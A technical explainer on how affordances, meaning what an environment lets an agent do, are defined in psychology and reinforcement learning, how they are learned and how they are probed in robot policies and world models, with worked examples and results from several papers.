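# How learned agents and world models represent what an environment lets them do

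## What is an affordance, and what would it mean for a network to represent one?

An affordance is something that an environment allows a particular agent to do. The idea comes from the psychology of perception. Machine learning researchers adopted it because a robot, much like an animal, has to work out which of the actions it could attempt in its current situation would succeed.

A doorway 60 cm wide affords passage to a cylindrical wheeled robot 45 cm across but not to one 75 cm across, so a description of the doorway alone can't determine which robot gets through. Both robots are embodied agents, meaning agents that sense and act through a body of a definite size, shape and strength. Each runs a policy, a learned mapping from what it observes (here, camera images) to what it does (here, wheel speeds). A robot may also have a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from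 a state and an action, though many robots have a policy and no separate world model. With a good world model, the wide robot's software could predict before any movement that driving forward would end against the door frame.

### A property of agent and environment together

In his 1979 chapter *The Theory of Affordances*, the psychologist James J. Gibson defined the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes", for good or ill. They depend on the animal as well as the environment, so measuring the environment in centimetres and kilograms is not enough to identify them. Ground supports standing if it is level and rigid enough for the animal's weight, so the surface of a pond can hold up a water bug but not a horse. A seat is a surface at knee height, which is lower for a child than for an adult. A human hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not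 a ten-inch one.

Gibson also held that an affordance does not change with the agent's needs. In his view, a postbox affords mailing letters whether or not anyone has one to send. He was arguing against the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka, who held that a postbox attracts only a person with a letter to mail. By Gibson's account, the doorway also affords passage to the narrow robot while the robot is charging and has no reason to go through. So if a signal inside a network rises only when the robot's goal lies beyond the door, it probably tracks the goal or the robot's next move, not the affordance.

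Ecological psychologists, who work in Gibson's tradition, still disagree about what an affordance is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the standard view since 1981 treats it as a disposition of the object, like the fragility of glass, which pairs with a matching ability in the animal. A rival view treats it as a relation between the object and the animal. Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018), in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, report the philosopher Anthony Chemero's objection to the standard view that a disposition always shows itself under the right conditions, whereas an animal can try to use an affordance and fail. Any account of affordances for robots has to allow for such failures.

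### Stairs, leg length and the chance of success

The classic measurement of an affordance comes from stair climbing. William Warren's *Perceiving affordances* (1984) reported three experiments that varied the height of a step relative to the climber's legs. As Lobo and colleagues describe the procedure, Warren showed steps of different heights to a group of short people and a group of tall people, and asked whether they could climb each one. The critical height was the one people judged climbable half the times they saw it. It was greater in centimetres for the tall group, but when Warren divided it by leg length, the difference disappeared, and the boundary for both groups was 0.88 of leg length.

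The number follows from the geometry of the leg:

critical riser height = leg length + upper leg − lower leg

The highest stair riser a person can step onto depends on leg length. When someone stands on one straight leg, the hip is one leg length above the floor. If they raise the other thigh until it touches the trunk, the knee is one upper-leg length above the hip, and the lower leg hangs down from there. *On possibilities for action*, a review of affordance research by Barsingerhorn, Zaal and colleagues (2012), gives the average upper leg as 0.44 of total leg length, which leaves 0.56 for the lower leg. The foot can then reach 1 + 0.44 − 0.56 = 0.88 of leg length, so the highest riser for an 80 cm leg is about 70 cm. Warren also found that climbers used the least energy when the riser was 0.26 of leg length (about 21 cm for the same leg), and that people could pick out this riser by eye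 very accurately.

Psychologists call this kind of affordance body-scaled because the ratio of an environmental measurement to a body measurement determines it. The 0.88 is a boundary in people's judgements that agrees with a geometric model, but it was not measured from successful climbs. It also leaves out strength and flexibility. When Jürgen Konczak and colleagues added hip flexibility and leg strength in 1992, their predictions of the highest step people actually managed were more accurate than predictions from leg length alone. In another experiment covered in the review by Barsingerhorn and colleagues, Leonard Mark put 10 cm blocks under people's feet and asked them for the highest seat and the highest step they could use. At first they answered as if they had no blocks on. After some experience their answers moved to the new limits, even though they still overestimated the blocks'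 height, so a better estimate of that height cannot explain the correction.

A single boundary is also a simplification. Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, plotted how often two people walked through openings of various widths without turning their shoulders. A narrow-shouldered woman succeeded half the time at 46.6 cm, and a broad-shouldered man at 55.2 cm. Near those widths, each person sometimes got through and sometimes did not, and the variance of the man's curve was twice that of the woman's. The curves imply that at 50 cm she would succeed almost every time and he would almost never succeed. Franchak and Adolph argue that the affordance is the whole curve, the probability of success at every width. They object in particular to defining the limit by a person's best performance, because an erratic walker's best attempt is further from their average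 than a steady walker's is.

Their data also show that a static measurement of the body may be a poor guide to which gaps a person can fit through. Walkers sway from side to side, so they need more room than their shoulders take up. A pregnant woman studied over several months squeezed sideways through gaps narrower than her torso by compressing her body.

### Availability, achievable success and policy success

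If we define an affordance as a probability of success, we also have to specify whose skill that probability assumes. Machine learning researchers use "affordance" for three different quantities, which need separate names.

*Availability* is whether the agent can execute an action in its current state, regardless of the outcome. *Achievable success* is how likely an intended outcome is under the best possible policy for the agent's body. *Policy success* is how likely that outcome is under the agent's current policy.

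They can easily differ in the doorway example, where the action is "drive forward now" and the intended outcome is that the robot is on the far side within two minutes.

| Situation | Availability of "drive forward now" | Achievable success | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow robot, well-trained policy | yes | near 1 | near 1 |
| Narrow robot, policy that steers into the frame | yes | near 1 | near 0 |
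| Wide robot, any policy | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow robot latched to its charger, policy that unlatches first | no | near 1 | near 1 |

Confusion usually starts with the wide robot. It can drive forward, since nothing stops its wheels from turning, but no sequence of commands will take it through. For the latched robot, the action is unavailable at this instant, but the outcome is still easily reachable.

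Policy success can never exceed achievable success, and it is easier to measure, by counting how often the robot gets through the doorway in a hundred attempts. One clean passage proves that achievable success is above zero, but a hundred collisions do not prove that it is zero, because the policy may steer badly. Ruling out passage takes other evidence, such as measurements showing that the robot is 75 cm wide and the doorway only 60 cm. The failures in a dataset gathered with one clumsy policy therefore cannot, on their own, distinguish doorways that no robot of this build could pass from doorways that this robot has not yet learned to pass.

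Achievable success also depends on the whole body and on the exact wording of the outcome. If the wide cylinder is replaced with a box 75 cm wide and 50 cm deep, on wheels that can roll sideways, the best policy turns the box and slides it through. But if the outcome is "pass through facing forwards", achievable success drops back to zero.

The same distinction applies to the human experiments. Warren's geometric model ignores skill and comes close to achievable success. Franchak and Adolph's curves measure policy success, since they record what two people did with the skill they had. In ordinary speech, saying that someone can do something may mean either. In a study by Brett Fajen and colleagues that Franchak and Adolph cite, people said whether they could catch various fly balls, and their answers matched their best performance rather than the point at which they caught half. Even a person's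 best catches depend on present skill, though, so they give only a lower bound on what the best possible policy could do with that body.

### Direct perception, and why researchers look inside networks anyway

Gibson held that an animal finds out what it can do by perceiving affordances directly. Surfaces reflect light in patterns that depend lawfully on their layout, and these patterns change as the animal moves its eyes, head and body. He argued that this structure contains enough information to specify what the surroundings afford. Lobo and colleagues explain that if this information is enough to guide action, the animal doesn't need to enrich it or build an internal representation from it. In Gibson's phrase, the nervous system "resonates" to the information. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an ant and a glob of honey. On the direct view, the ant perceives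 something edible without first identifying it as honey, recalling that honey contains sugar, and inferring that it can eat it.

Mistakes about affordances are awkward to explain. For example, an adult may walk into a closed glass door, and infants refuse to crawl onto a sturdy sheet of glass that extends over a drop. Gibson attributed both mistakes to misinformation, because the light specified air where there was glass. By contrast, Liao and Holz (2025) argue in *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* that people must infer affordances within an internal model of the world, because what they take to be possible can differ from what is possible. In their theory, each inferred affordance consists of a confidence that the action will succeed and a predicted utility, which is the expected value of its outcome. They support the theory with thought experiments about people, so even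 if it is right about people, it isn't evidence about what a trained network contains.

Machine-learning researchers can look for representations of affordances without first settling this dispute. A neural network takes in an image and produces motor commands, and each layer in between turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. An experimenter can record every activation, whereas nobody can record all the neural activity of a walking person, and can then measure whether the activations vary with passability. Finding that they do would not refute Gibson outright. He denied that perceivers infer affordances from an inner picture, and a layer whose activations simply respond to the optical pattern of a passable gap is not far from his idea of resonance.

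Behaviour alone is also ambiguous evidence of what an agent represents. Franchak and Adolph report that infants and adults choose more cautiously at ledges, where a mistake means falling, than at doorways, where it means getting stuck. A robot that stops in front of a gap might estimate a low chance of success. It could equally estimate a high chance but have a heavy penalty for scratched paint, or make no estimate and have a habit of stopping near walls.

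### Three senses of "represents"

The claim that a network represents an affordance can mean that information about the affordance can be decoded from the network's activations, that the network uses this information, or that the network was designed with an explicit variable for the affordance.

Information is *decodable* if a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, can extract it. To build a probe for the doorway, an experimenter shows the robot a thousand doorways, records one layer's activations for each, and labels each doorway passable or impassable. The probe is often a weighted sum of the activations, with weights trained to make the sum positive for passable doorways and negative for the rest. If the probe also sorts new doorways correctly, the layer carries information that correlates with passability.

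A good probe score is limited evidence that the network represents passability. The camera image already contains the width of the gap, and a layer may pass much of the image along whether or not any later computation depends on it. Even a network with random weights can do this. The probe may also have learned an accidental correlation in the data, such as brighter rooms behind wider doors. A large, flexible probe may even compute passability itself from information that the network never combines.

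Affordances also pose a problem of their own for probing, because they depend on the body as well as the environment. If the experiment uses only one robot, a probe for "passable" can succeed by decoding the width of the gap, which is a property of the doorway alone. Warren's remedy is to vary the body. If the experimenter trains one policy to drive robots of many widths, the same 60 cm gap has different labels for different robots, and only information about the relation between gap and body predicts them all. For a similar reason, it matters whether the labels record achievable success or the policy's own success. For a narrow robot with an excellent policy, the two nearly coincide, so no probe could show which one the layer tracks.

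To show that a network *uses* the information, an experimenter has to intervene by changing the network's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes too. Suppose the narrow robot faces a wide doorway. While the network processes the image, the experimenter replaces some of its activations with values recorded in front of a gap too small to pass, without changing the image. If the robot turns away from a doorway it would otherwise have driven through, those activations help cause the decision. The experimenter also needs to compare this result with the effect of a random change of the same size, because any large enough disturbance will upset the steering. A null result is harder to interpret, because a network may hold the same information in several places and the experimenter may have changed only one copy.

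An affordance has an *explicit variable* when engineers build one in, for instance a module that outputs a chance of success for each candidate action and a planner that discards actions with low scores. Researchers can read this number directly, without a probe. But if the module learned only from the robot's own attempts, it estimates the policy's chance of success, even if its designers call the output "affordance". The number may also be inaccurate, which a comparison with real attempts would reveal, or the planner may give it so little weight that setting it to zero doesn't change the robot's behavior.

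## How is an affordance defined mathematically?

A module that outputs a chance of success for each action needs a definition of success. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, have proposed two kinds. One compares an action's effect with its intended effect. The other predicts how well a particular policy would perform. Whether a novice and an expert with the same body have the same affordances depends on which definition is used.

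### Intents and the distance from them

*What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) starts from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an agent in an environment. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Every action is normally available in every state, so a robot facing a wall can still choose to drive forward, even though it will stay where it is.

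To pick out the actions worth considering, they attach an intent to each one. An intent is the outcome that the action should bring about, written as a probability distribution I_a(s) over next states. A state affords an action if the intended distribution is close enough to the true one:

d( I_a(s), P(· | s, a) ) ≤ ζ

Here ζ (zeta) is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The 2020 paper writes it as ε, and later papers from the same group write ζ. The distance d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

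d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance between the two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. The affordance set contains every state-action pair for which this distance is at most ζ. At ζ = 1 the set includes all pairs, and at ζ = 0 it may be empty if the world is noisy.

The test does not involve reward. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine, which affords making coffee even when the agent has an upset stomach and would be worse off drinking it. This agrees with Gibson's view of the postbox.

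Suppose a robot arm has its open gripper around a cup. The action is "close and lift", and the intent puts all its probability on "cup in hand". If the grasp succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the cup on the table, then

d = ½ ( |1 − 0.9| + |0 − 0.1| ) = 0.1

and at ζ = 0.2 the state affords the grasp. If the cup is wet and the chance of success drops to 0.7, the distance is 0.3 and the state no longer affords it. Now an engineer changes the gripper and leaves the arm, the wet cup and the command as they were.

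| Gripper | Chance of "cup in hand" | Distance from intent | Afforded at ζ = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth fingers, wet cup | 0.7 | 0.3 | no |
| Rubber pads, wet cup | 0.95 | 0.05 | yes |
| Fingers too short to hold the cup | 0 | 1 | no |

The intent is the same in every row. The definition depends on the body only through the transition probabilities, which describe what happens when this gripper closes on this cup.

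When an intent names a single outcome, as here, the distance is one minus the chance of success, so ζ = 0.2 means "works at least 80% of the time". The test is less intuitive when an intent spreads its probability over several outcomes. If a designer writes an intent of 70% "in hand" and 30% "on the table", a grasp that never fails is 0.3 away from it and fails the test at ζ = 0.2, because the distance measures agreement with the intent, not the quality of the result. In their learning experiments, Khetarpal and colleagues simply checked whether each transition completed an intent, such as moving right by more than a set amount, and trained a classifier to predict this.

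The result of a single command, such as telling the gripper to close, depends only on the body and the surroundings, not on the controller's skill. The 2020 definition therefore captures how likely one action is to succeed with this body, and the highest such probability among all the actions is the achievable success of that one-step outcome. The definition does not capture whether an action is available. "Drive forward" is available to the wide robot at the doorway, but the action's distance from the intent "on the far side" is 1.

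### Options, and families of tasks

Fetching a cup takes hundreds of motor commands. Reinforcement learning researchers represent such a course of action as an *option*, which has an initiation set (the states in which it may start), an internal policy, and a rule for when to stop. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) extended intents to options in *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*. The intent of an option is a distribution over trajectories, the sequences of states and actions from the option's start to its end. A state affords the option if this distribution lies within ζ of the one that the option's policy produces. A single action is an option that stops after one step. Khetarpal and colleagues expect most useful intents to specify only where the option ends, and perhaps how long it takes.

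*The Paradox of Choice* (Nica, Khetarpal and Precup, 2022) uses a shorter version, in which a state affords an option if the probability of reaching a given subgoal before the option stops is above a threshold. In both versions, affordances depend on the agent's skill, meaning how well the option's internal policy succeeds. Retraining that policy changes the trajectories, which can change the affordance set even if the body stays the same.

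An affordance may also hold in one task and fail in the next. In Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, an affordance set is δ-robust if, for every pair in it, the following holds over tasks T drawn at random from a distribution:

Pr( d ≥ ζ in task T ) ≤ δ

Suppose the grasp succeeds 90% of the time on an open table, but in 5% of tasks the cup sits under a glass dome. At ζ = 0.2, the grasp is robust for δ = 0.1 but not for δ = 0.01. The paper's example is a robot arm on a tabletop. In almost any task, the arm can pick up a block that has nothing on top, but it can put one block inside another only if there is a hollow block of the right size. Khetarpal and colleagues call the first kind of intent task-agnostic and attribute it to the robot's embodiment. But their distribution covers only tasks, and they leave robots whose shape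 changes to future work, so an affordance that is robust in their sense can still disappear when someone swaps the gripper.

### Affordances as predictions about a policy

Graves, Günther and Luo (2020), in *Affordance as general value function*, define an affordance as an option together with a prediction of how well its policy would do. In reinforcement learning a value function gives the total reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows a given policy. A *general* value function replaces the reward with any measurable signal c, such as the firmness of a grasp or the distance to other cars:

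V(s) = expected sum of c while following policy τ from s until the option stops

They also allow later signals to count for less. Without this discount, if c is 1 at the moment of success and 0 at every other time, the sum is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. V is then the probability that τ succeeds, which is policy success.

Two robots with identical arms and grippers might differ only in their policies for fetching the same cup. One runs an expert policy that slows down before contact and succeeds 95% of the time. The other runs a novice policy that often knocks the cup over and succeeds 40% of the time. By the definition of Graves and colleagues, the robots have different affordances, 0.95 and 0.4. They accept this consequence, describing affordances as "inseparable from and specific to the agent's skills or abilities". The robots' affordances also differ under the 2021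 definition for options. At ζ = 0.2, the expert's option qualifies with a distance of 0.05, but the novice's does not, with a distance of 0.6. The robots have the same affordances only under the 2020 definition, and only for a single command, such as "close and lift", given from the same position.

To get achievable success out of a general value function, one would have to take its highest value over all the policies the body could run:

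achievable success = max over τ of V(s)

For both arms this is at least 0.95, since the novice's arm could run the expert's policy.

Graves and colleagues also include availability in this scheme, through the option's initiation set, the states in which the agent can execute the option. However, they also suggest limiting that set to states where predicted success meets a minimum, which makes it depend on policy success. *LISPR* (2020), a framework for reusing learned policies, builds initiation sets this way with learned success predictors.

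Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues, in *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe a pessimistic bias that can arise while a robot is still learning. If the policy fails from a state early on, that state drops out of the initiation set. The robot then stops trying the option from there, so its policy gets no practice there and the state stays excluded even if a better policy would succeed. To counter this, they estimate the current policy's success with a general value function and add states that the robot has rarely tried or where its success rate has recently been changing, since a better policy might still succeed there.

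There is still a good case for defining an affordance by policy success, because a robot deciding what to do in the next second has to act with the policy it has. Graves and colleagues give the example of a car turning left across oncoming traffic, where a gap can open and close within a second. A network can map sensor readings to a prediction of success in one pass, without simulating each intermediate step. They argue that this comes close to Gibson's direct perception, but concede that it is not a full account of it.

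### What a shorter list of actions saves

Suppose a robot has 20 actions and looks for a five-step plan. There are 20⁵ = 3,200,000 possible sequences. If each state affords only four of the actions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences, or 3,125 times fewer. For a ten-step plan, there are almost ten million times fewer.

Savings this large apply to planners that try out whole sequences of actions. Value iteration, a common alternative, repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, so the work per round grows only in proportion to the number of actions. Khetarpal and colleagues (2020) used value iteration on grids from 7 to 25 squares wide, where each action failed half the time. Planning with only the afforded actions was significantly faster, mainly on grids wider than 15 squares. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) gives saved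 computation as the reason for options to have initiation sets.

Their planner also used the intents in place of the true transition probabilities, which introduces errors. The 2020 paper proves that the resulting loss in value is at most

2 ζ γ R_max / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and γ is the discount factor, which makes each later step count for less. The loss vanishes as the intents become exact, but the bound is loose. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.1 it comes to 18, although no policy can collect more than 10 in total. It is informative only if ζ is below about 0.056, so it is little help in choosing a tolerance.

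Affordances can also make a world model easier to learn. An agent with little data has poor estimates for the actions it has seldom tried, and these estimates may mislead a planner. Excluding those actions removes the bad estimates, at the risk of excluding a good action too. Khetarpal and colleagues tested this trade-off in a 19 × 19 maze. With 25 to 200 short random trajectories, a filter of intermediate strictness produced the best plans. With more data, larger affordance sets did better.

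Another of their experiments compares *partial models*, which predict only for afforded actions, with full models. An agent moved around a square box divided by a wall. The researchers trained five full models on every transition and five partial models only on transitions that a learned classifier labeled as completing an intent. The training losses were similar, but the predictions near the wall differed. For a small step away from the wall, two of the five full models were wrong, while all five partial models were nearly perfect. For a step longer than any in the training data, only one full model gave a good prediction, while all the partial models gave reasonable ones. When the long step pointed into the wall, full models predicted that the agent would pass through it. The partial models made no prediction because the classifier had ruled the step out.

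The partial models had less to learn, only that the new position is the old one plus the step, with some noise, while the classifier accounted for the wall. Accurate predictions from a partial model therefore depend on a second component that determines when to use it.

The 2021 experiments separate the benefit for planning from the benefit for learning. Khetarpal and colleagues used a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid. With 500 states and 75 pre-trained options (drive to, pick up at, or drop off at each of the 25 squares), there are 37,500 state-option pairs. Cutting these to 25,000 by removing the options that only drive somewhere made no significant difference. Cutting them to 4,000 by keeping only pick-ups and drop-offs at the four designated stops let the agent learn a useful model from much less data. A classifier trained alongside the model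 found an even smaller set of 2,000 pairs that also worked well.

When the researchers applied the same filters only during planning and kept the model fixed, the success rate did not improve, so the gain had come from a better model. This is compatible with the faster planning reported in 2020, because the taxi experiment measured how often plans succeeded, not how long they took to compute.

### When the filter drops a needed action

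If an affordance filter wrongly removes an action the task requires, the planner can't complete the task however long it searches. In one of the 2026 tests, a simulated arm had to stack three blocks. The planner had a perfect world model, because it used the simulator itself, but its search budget was fixed. As the researchers made the affordance filter less accurate, performance fell until the search failed outright.

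The 2026 paper, which also proves that sufficiently competent agents encode a partial model of their afforded actions, addresses this by letting the search occasionally pick actions that are not on the list. If k of the n actions are listed, each step of the search picks a listed action with total probability 1 − ε and an unlisted one with total probability ε. These probabilities are split equally within each group, so each listed action has probability (1 − ε)/k and each unlisted action has probability ε/(n − k). Setting ε = 0 gives the strict filter, and setting ε = (n − k)/n removes the filter by making all n actions equally likely.

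Because the best ε isn't known in advance, the adaptive version draws ε at random before each attempt. For plans of L steps, it draws from 2L + 3 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that the expected number of attempts is at most e(2L + 3) times the number needed with the best ε for each task, where e ≈ 2.718. For five-step plans, this factor is about 35.

The table gives the expected number of attempts for the robot with 20 actions, four of them listed. These numbers come from the formulas and assume that exactly one five-step sequence solves the task and that it always works.

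| Steps of the solution that need an unlisted action | Strict filter | Best ε | Adaptive ε | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 | about 5,300 | 3,200,000 |
| 1 | never succeeds | 50,000 | about 135,000 | 3,200,000 |
| 3 | never succeeds | about 1,900,000 | about 4,300,000 | 3,200,000 |

In the second row the best ε is 0.2. Each of the four listed steps then has probability 0.2 and the unlisted step has probability 0.0125, so the whole sequence has probability 0.00002, or one success in 50,000 attempts. If the list is complete, the adaptive version needs about five times as many attempts as the strict filter. If one action is missing, it still needs less than a twentieth of the attempts that unfiltered search does. With three steps missing, unfiltered search would be quicker. The theorem assumes a search that samples whole sequences blindly until one works, so the figures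 would be different for a planner that learns from its failed attempts.

### Who writes the intents?

The main weakness of the intent-based definition is that someone has to supply the intents. In the 2020 and 2021 experiments, the researchers wrote them by hand, and that choice determines which actions count as afforded. In a grid world, a square halfway along the left-hand wall affords three moves if the intent is "change position" and none if the intent is "move left". Leaving out an intent can exclude an action the agent needs, just as an inaccurate classifier can.

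General value functions have the same problem, because someone has to choose the signal to predict. Graves and colleagues say engineers can usually identify suitable signals by hand, and leave automatic discovery as an open problem. Nica and colleagues learn affordances and option policies together, but also rely on subgoals chosen using domain knowledge.

One reply is to learn the intents from experience. In 2020 Khetarpal and colleagues pointed to methods for discovering subgoals, and in 2021 they proposed an algorithm that would alternate between learning intents and learning affordances so that each could correct errors in the other. They tested neither idea. Other researchers do without intents and keep whatever actions help the agent earn reward. GrASP, cited by Bagaria and colleagues, learns affordances for tree search this way. But a filter trained on reward keeps actions for their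 usefulness, so it could remove the coffee machine from the options of the agent with the upset stomach even though the machine still works.

A pretrained model can also propose the intents. In *Cracking the Code of Action*, Cherif, Kondrup and colleagues (2025) call specifying intents an open problem and use a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to do it. From screenshots of a simple web task, the model generates intents such as "click on a tab" and a program that finds the matching places on the screen. A reinforcement learning agent then chooses only among those places, rather than among all 4,096 combinations of action type and screen position.

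Cherif and colleagues report a more than tenfold gain in sample efficiency after 1,000 training steps, compared with the same agent without the program. They measured this on 23 tasks, most of which they chose because the programs for them were accurate. The method failed on tasks such as clicking the line that bisects an angle, which have no distinct object for the program to find. Training fails if a program excludes too many of the needed actions, so they suggest giving excluded actions a low probability instead of zero, much like the correction in the 2026 theorem.

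People are also still involved in the process. For each task, Cherif and colleagues labelled the correct actions on five screens by hand and used these labels to choose between candidate programs. In the 2026 robot experiments, the intents come from sentences that the researchers wrote into a prompt, such as the rule that a block is movable only if nothing is on top of it. Khetarpal and colleagues regard this as a limitation and consider the kind of program-writing that Cherif and colleagues tried more promising.

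## What do affordance-learning methods measure?

Researchers have trained affordance networks on labels from regions that people marked on photographs, videos of people handling objects, robots' own attempts, and the value functions of trained skills. They call all of these labels "affordances", but some depend only on the object, while others also depend on the robot's body and current policy.

### Where the labels come from

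Much of the work with human labels treats affordance learning as image segmentation, where a network assigns a category to every pixel. *Recent Advances of Deep Robotic Affordance Learning* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cup, with "graspable" pixels on the handle and "containable" pixels in the hollow. AffordanceNet (2018) finds the objects in a photograph and labels their parts in this way. AGD20K, a common benchmark, covers 50 kinds of object and 36 affordances. Its test images have heatmaps built from points that people marked, so the target is a distribution over the image rather than a sharp outline.

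These labels depend on the object, not the robot. A mug's handle has the same label for a two-finger gripper, a suction cup and a robot with no arm. If the labels are based on any body, it is a human one. The AGD20K images for the action "hold" include beds and chairs. *Robo-ABC* (2024), which transfers grasp points between kinds of object, leaves these out of its tests because they are too large for a robot to grasp.

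Videos of people can supply labels without annotators. A program finds the frames in which a hand touches an object and records the points of contact. These points show where skilled people touched objects for a particular purpose. People usually lift a pan by its handle, so the rim collects few contact points even if a robot's gripper could hold it securely. The videos also contain few failed attempts, so a lack of contact doesn't show that a part can't be grasped.

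Robots can make their own labels by trying actions. In Where2Act (Kaichun Mo and colleagues, 2021), a simulated gripper makes short scripted movements, such as pushes and pulls, and the simulator records which ones work. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the network estimates how actionable each point is, proposes gripper orientations, and predicts whether the movement will succeed. The labels depend on both the gripper and the script, so a failed pull may mean that the drawer is stuck or that the scripted pull is too crude.

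Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *MoMa-Kitchen* to label positions on the floor. They placed simulated robots with six different arms around a target object, at distances up to the arm's full reach, and recorded whether each robot could grasp or move the object from there. The labels depend on the body, since a position that works for a long arm may fail for a short one. Their network receives the arm's reach and the height of its base, but removing these inputs only reduced the share of simulated attempts that succeeded from its top-ranked position from 72% to 70%. They suggest one reason is that the network's information about the bodies varied little, since only one robot had a base of a different height.

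The fourth source is a value function, which can give a skill's chance of success, as Graves and colleagues proposed. SayCan, a 2022 system from Google, is the best-known example. A language model estimates how well each of the robot's skills fits the instruction, and a value function estimates from the camera image how likely the skill is to succeed now. The robot runs the skill with the highest product. Suppose someone asks it to wipe up a spill when there is no sponge in view (the numbers are invented):

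| Skill | Language-model score | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

If the robot used only the language model's scores, it would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying each skill's score by its value ranks looking for a sponge first. But a skill with a low value can still be chosen. If a skill has a score of 0.8 and a value of 0.3, its product is 0.24, which is higher than the 0.2 for a skill with a score of 0.2 and a value of 1, so the robot attempts the skill that fails 70% of the time over the one that always works.

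SayCan's affordance values estimate how likely a skill's policy is to succeed. If engineers improve the grasping skill by retraining it, the sponge's affordance value rises, although neither the sponge nor the arm has changed.

| Source of the label | Depends on the object? | Depends on the body? | Depends on the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions marked by people | yes | only on an assumed human body | no |
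| Contact points in human video | yes | on the human hand | on the person's skill and purpose |
| Outcomes of robot trials | yes | yes | on the script or policy that made the attempt |
| Value function of a skill | yes | yes | on the trained skill |

None of these sources isolates availability, which is whether an action can be executed at all. A simulator that rejects impossible actions can isolate it.

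### Learning which actions are available

*Visual Semantic Planning using Deep Successor Representations* (Zhu, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) trained agents in ten simulated kitchens, each with about 53 objects and 80 actions. The actions are whole steps, such as "open the fridge" or "pick up the mug", and each fails unless its preconditions are met. For example, the agent can open the fridge only when standing in front of it with the door closed. The agent is never shown these rules, so it has to learn them from images and the results of its actions.

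Their network uses successor representations, which separate what will happen from how much it is worth. For a state s and an action a, the network computes a list of features φ(s, a) and predicts the immediate reward as a weighted sum of them:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w

It also predicts the successor features ψ(s, a), the expected sum of the features from this step onwards, with later steps counting for less. The same weights then give the long-run value of the action:

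Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

When the task changes but the kitchen stays the same, only w has to change. Zhu and colleagues took a network that had learned to search for a bowl, froze everything except w, and retrained it to search for lettuce, an egg, a container or an apple. It learned much faster than a network trained from scratch, and more of its actions succeeded.

One study counted how often each agent's actions succeeded during its tasks, to find out which training methods teach an agent to avoid failing actions without being told which actions fail. The study reports that the agents received a small penalty for every step and no signal that marked an action as failed. A3C, a standard method that learns by trial and error from rewards, did not learn to filter out useless actions. The agents trained by imitation made far fewer failed attempts. They were two classifiers that copied a planner's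 actions, one with memory and one without, and a successor network trained on the planner's examples.

The simple explanation for this result is that the planner never proposes an action whose preconditions are unmet, so an agent that copies it well will rarely fail. The agent may have learned when the fridge can be opened, or only when the planner tends to open it. The paper's appendix also introduces a discrepancy by listing a penalty of 5 for invalid actions in the easy and medium tasks. This penalty would signal failed actions to any agent that learned from rewards. It could also affect the successor network, which learns to predict rewards even during imitation. The two classifiers provide the cleanest evidence because they learned only from the planner's choices.

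Zhu and colleagues' comparison also included an agent that chose at random among valid actions, which shows how much it helps just to know which actions are available. Easy tasks involved opening or closing one appliance or cabinet, medium tasks involved collecting several items, and hard tasks involved finding an item and putting it somewhere.

| Agent | Easy: average steps when successful | Medium: success | Hard: success |
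|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 696 | 0% | 4% |
| Random valid actions | 64 | 2% | 36% |
| A3C | 101 | 0% | 4% |
| Planner-copying classifier, no memory | 2.4 | 65% | 65% |
| Planner-copying classifier, with memory | 2.9 | 80% | 66% |
| Successor network, imitation | 2.7 | 80% | 65% |
| Optimal planner | 2.4 | 100% | 100% |

Restricting a random agent to valid actions made it about eleven times faster on the easy tasks and nine times as successful on the hard ones. The restricted agent even outperformed A3C. But it almost never completed a medium task, because knowing which actions are valid isn't enough to know which ones lead to the goal.

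In a separate run, Zhu and colleagues gave the network explicit feedback on which actions succeeded. An agent acted at random for 10,000 episodes and received +1 for each successful action and −1 for each failure. The network then predicted the reward for random pairs of states and actions with an ROC-AUC of 0.91, which means a randomly chosen successful pair had a 91% chance of getting a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing would give 50%. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, successful and unsuccessful pairs formed separate clusters, even where the images were very similar and only the action differed.

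The 0.91 result therefore shows that a network can learn from explicit feedback which actions are available, but it isn't evidence that an agent trained only to complete tasks would learn this. It also doesn't measure the effects of an agent's body or motor skill, since these actions work whenever their preconditions hold.

An agent can often make an unavailable action available by taking another action first. In a later version of this simulator, *Planning with Affordances* (Mangannavar, 2025) used learned models to propose positions from which the agent could pick up or open an object. A planner can then send the agent to one of these positions instead of ruling the action out.

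### How researchers score a predicted affordance map

For methods that predict regions of an image, researchers usually compare the predictions with human labels. *Affordances in Robotic Tasks* (2020), a survey, found that the field had no standard set of metrics, but several are now common. In the formulas below, P is the prediction and Q is the truth, each a set of numbers that add up to 1 over the image.

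*Intersection over union* applies to regions with sharp edges. It is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the total area they cover together.

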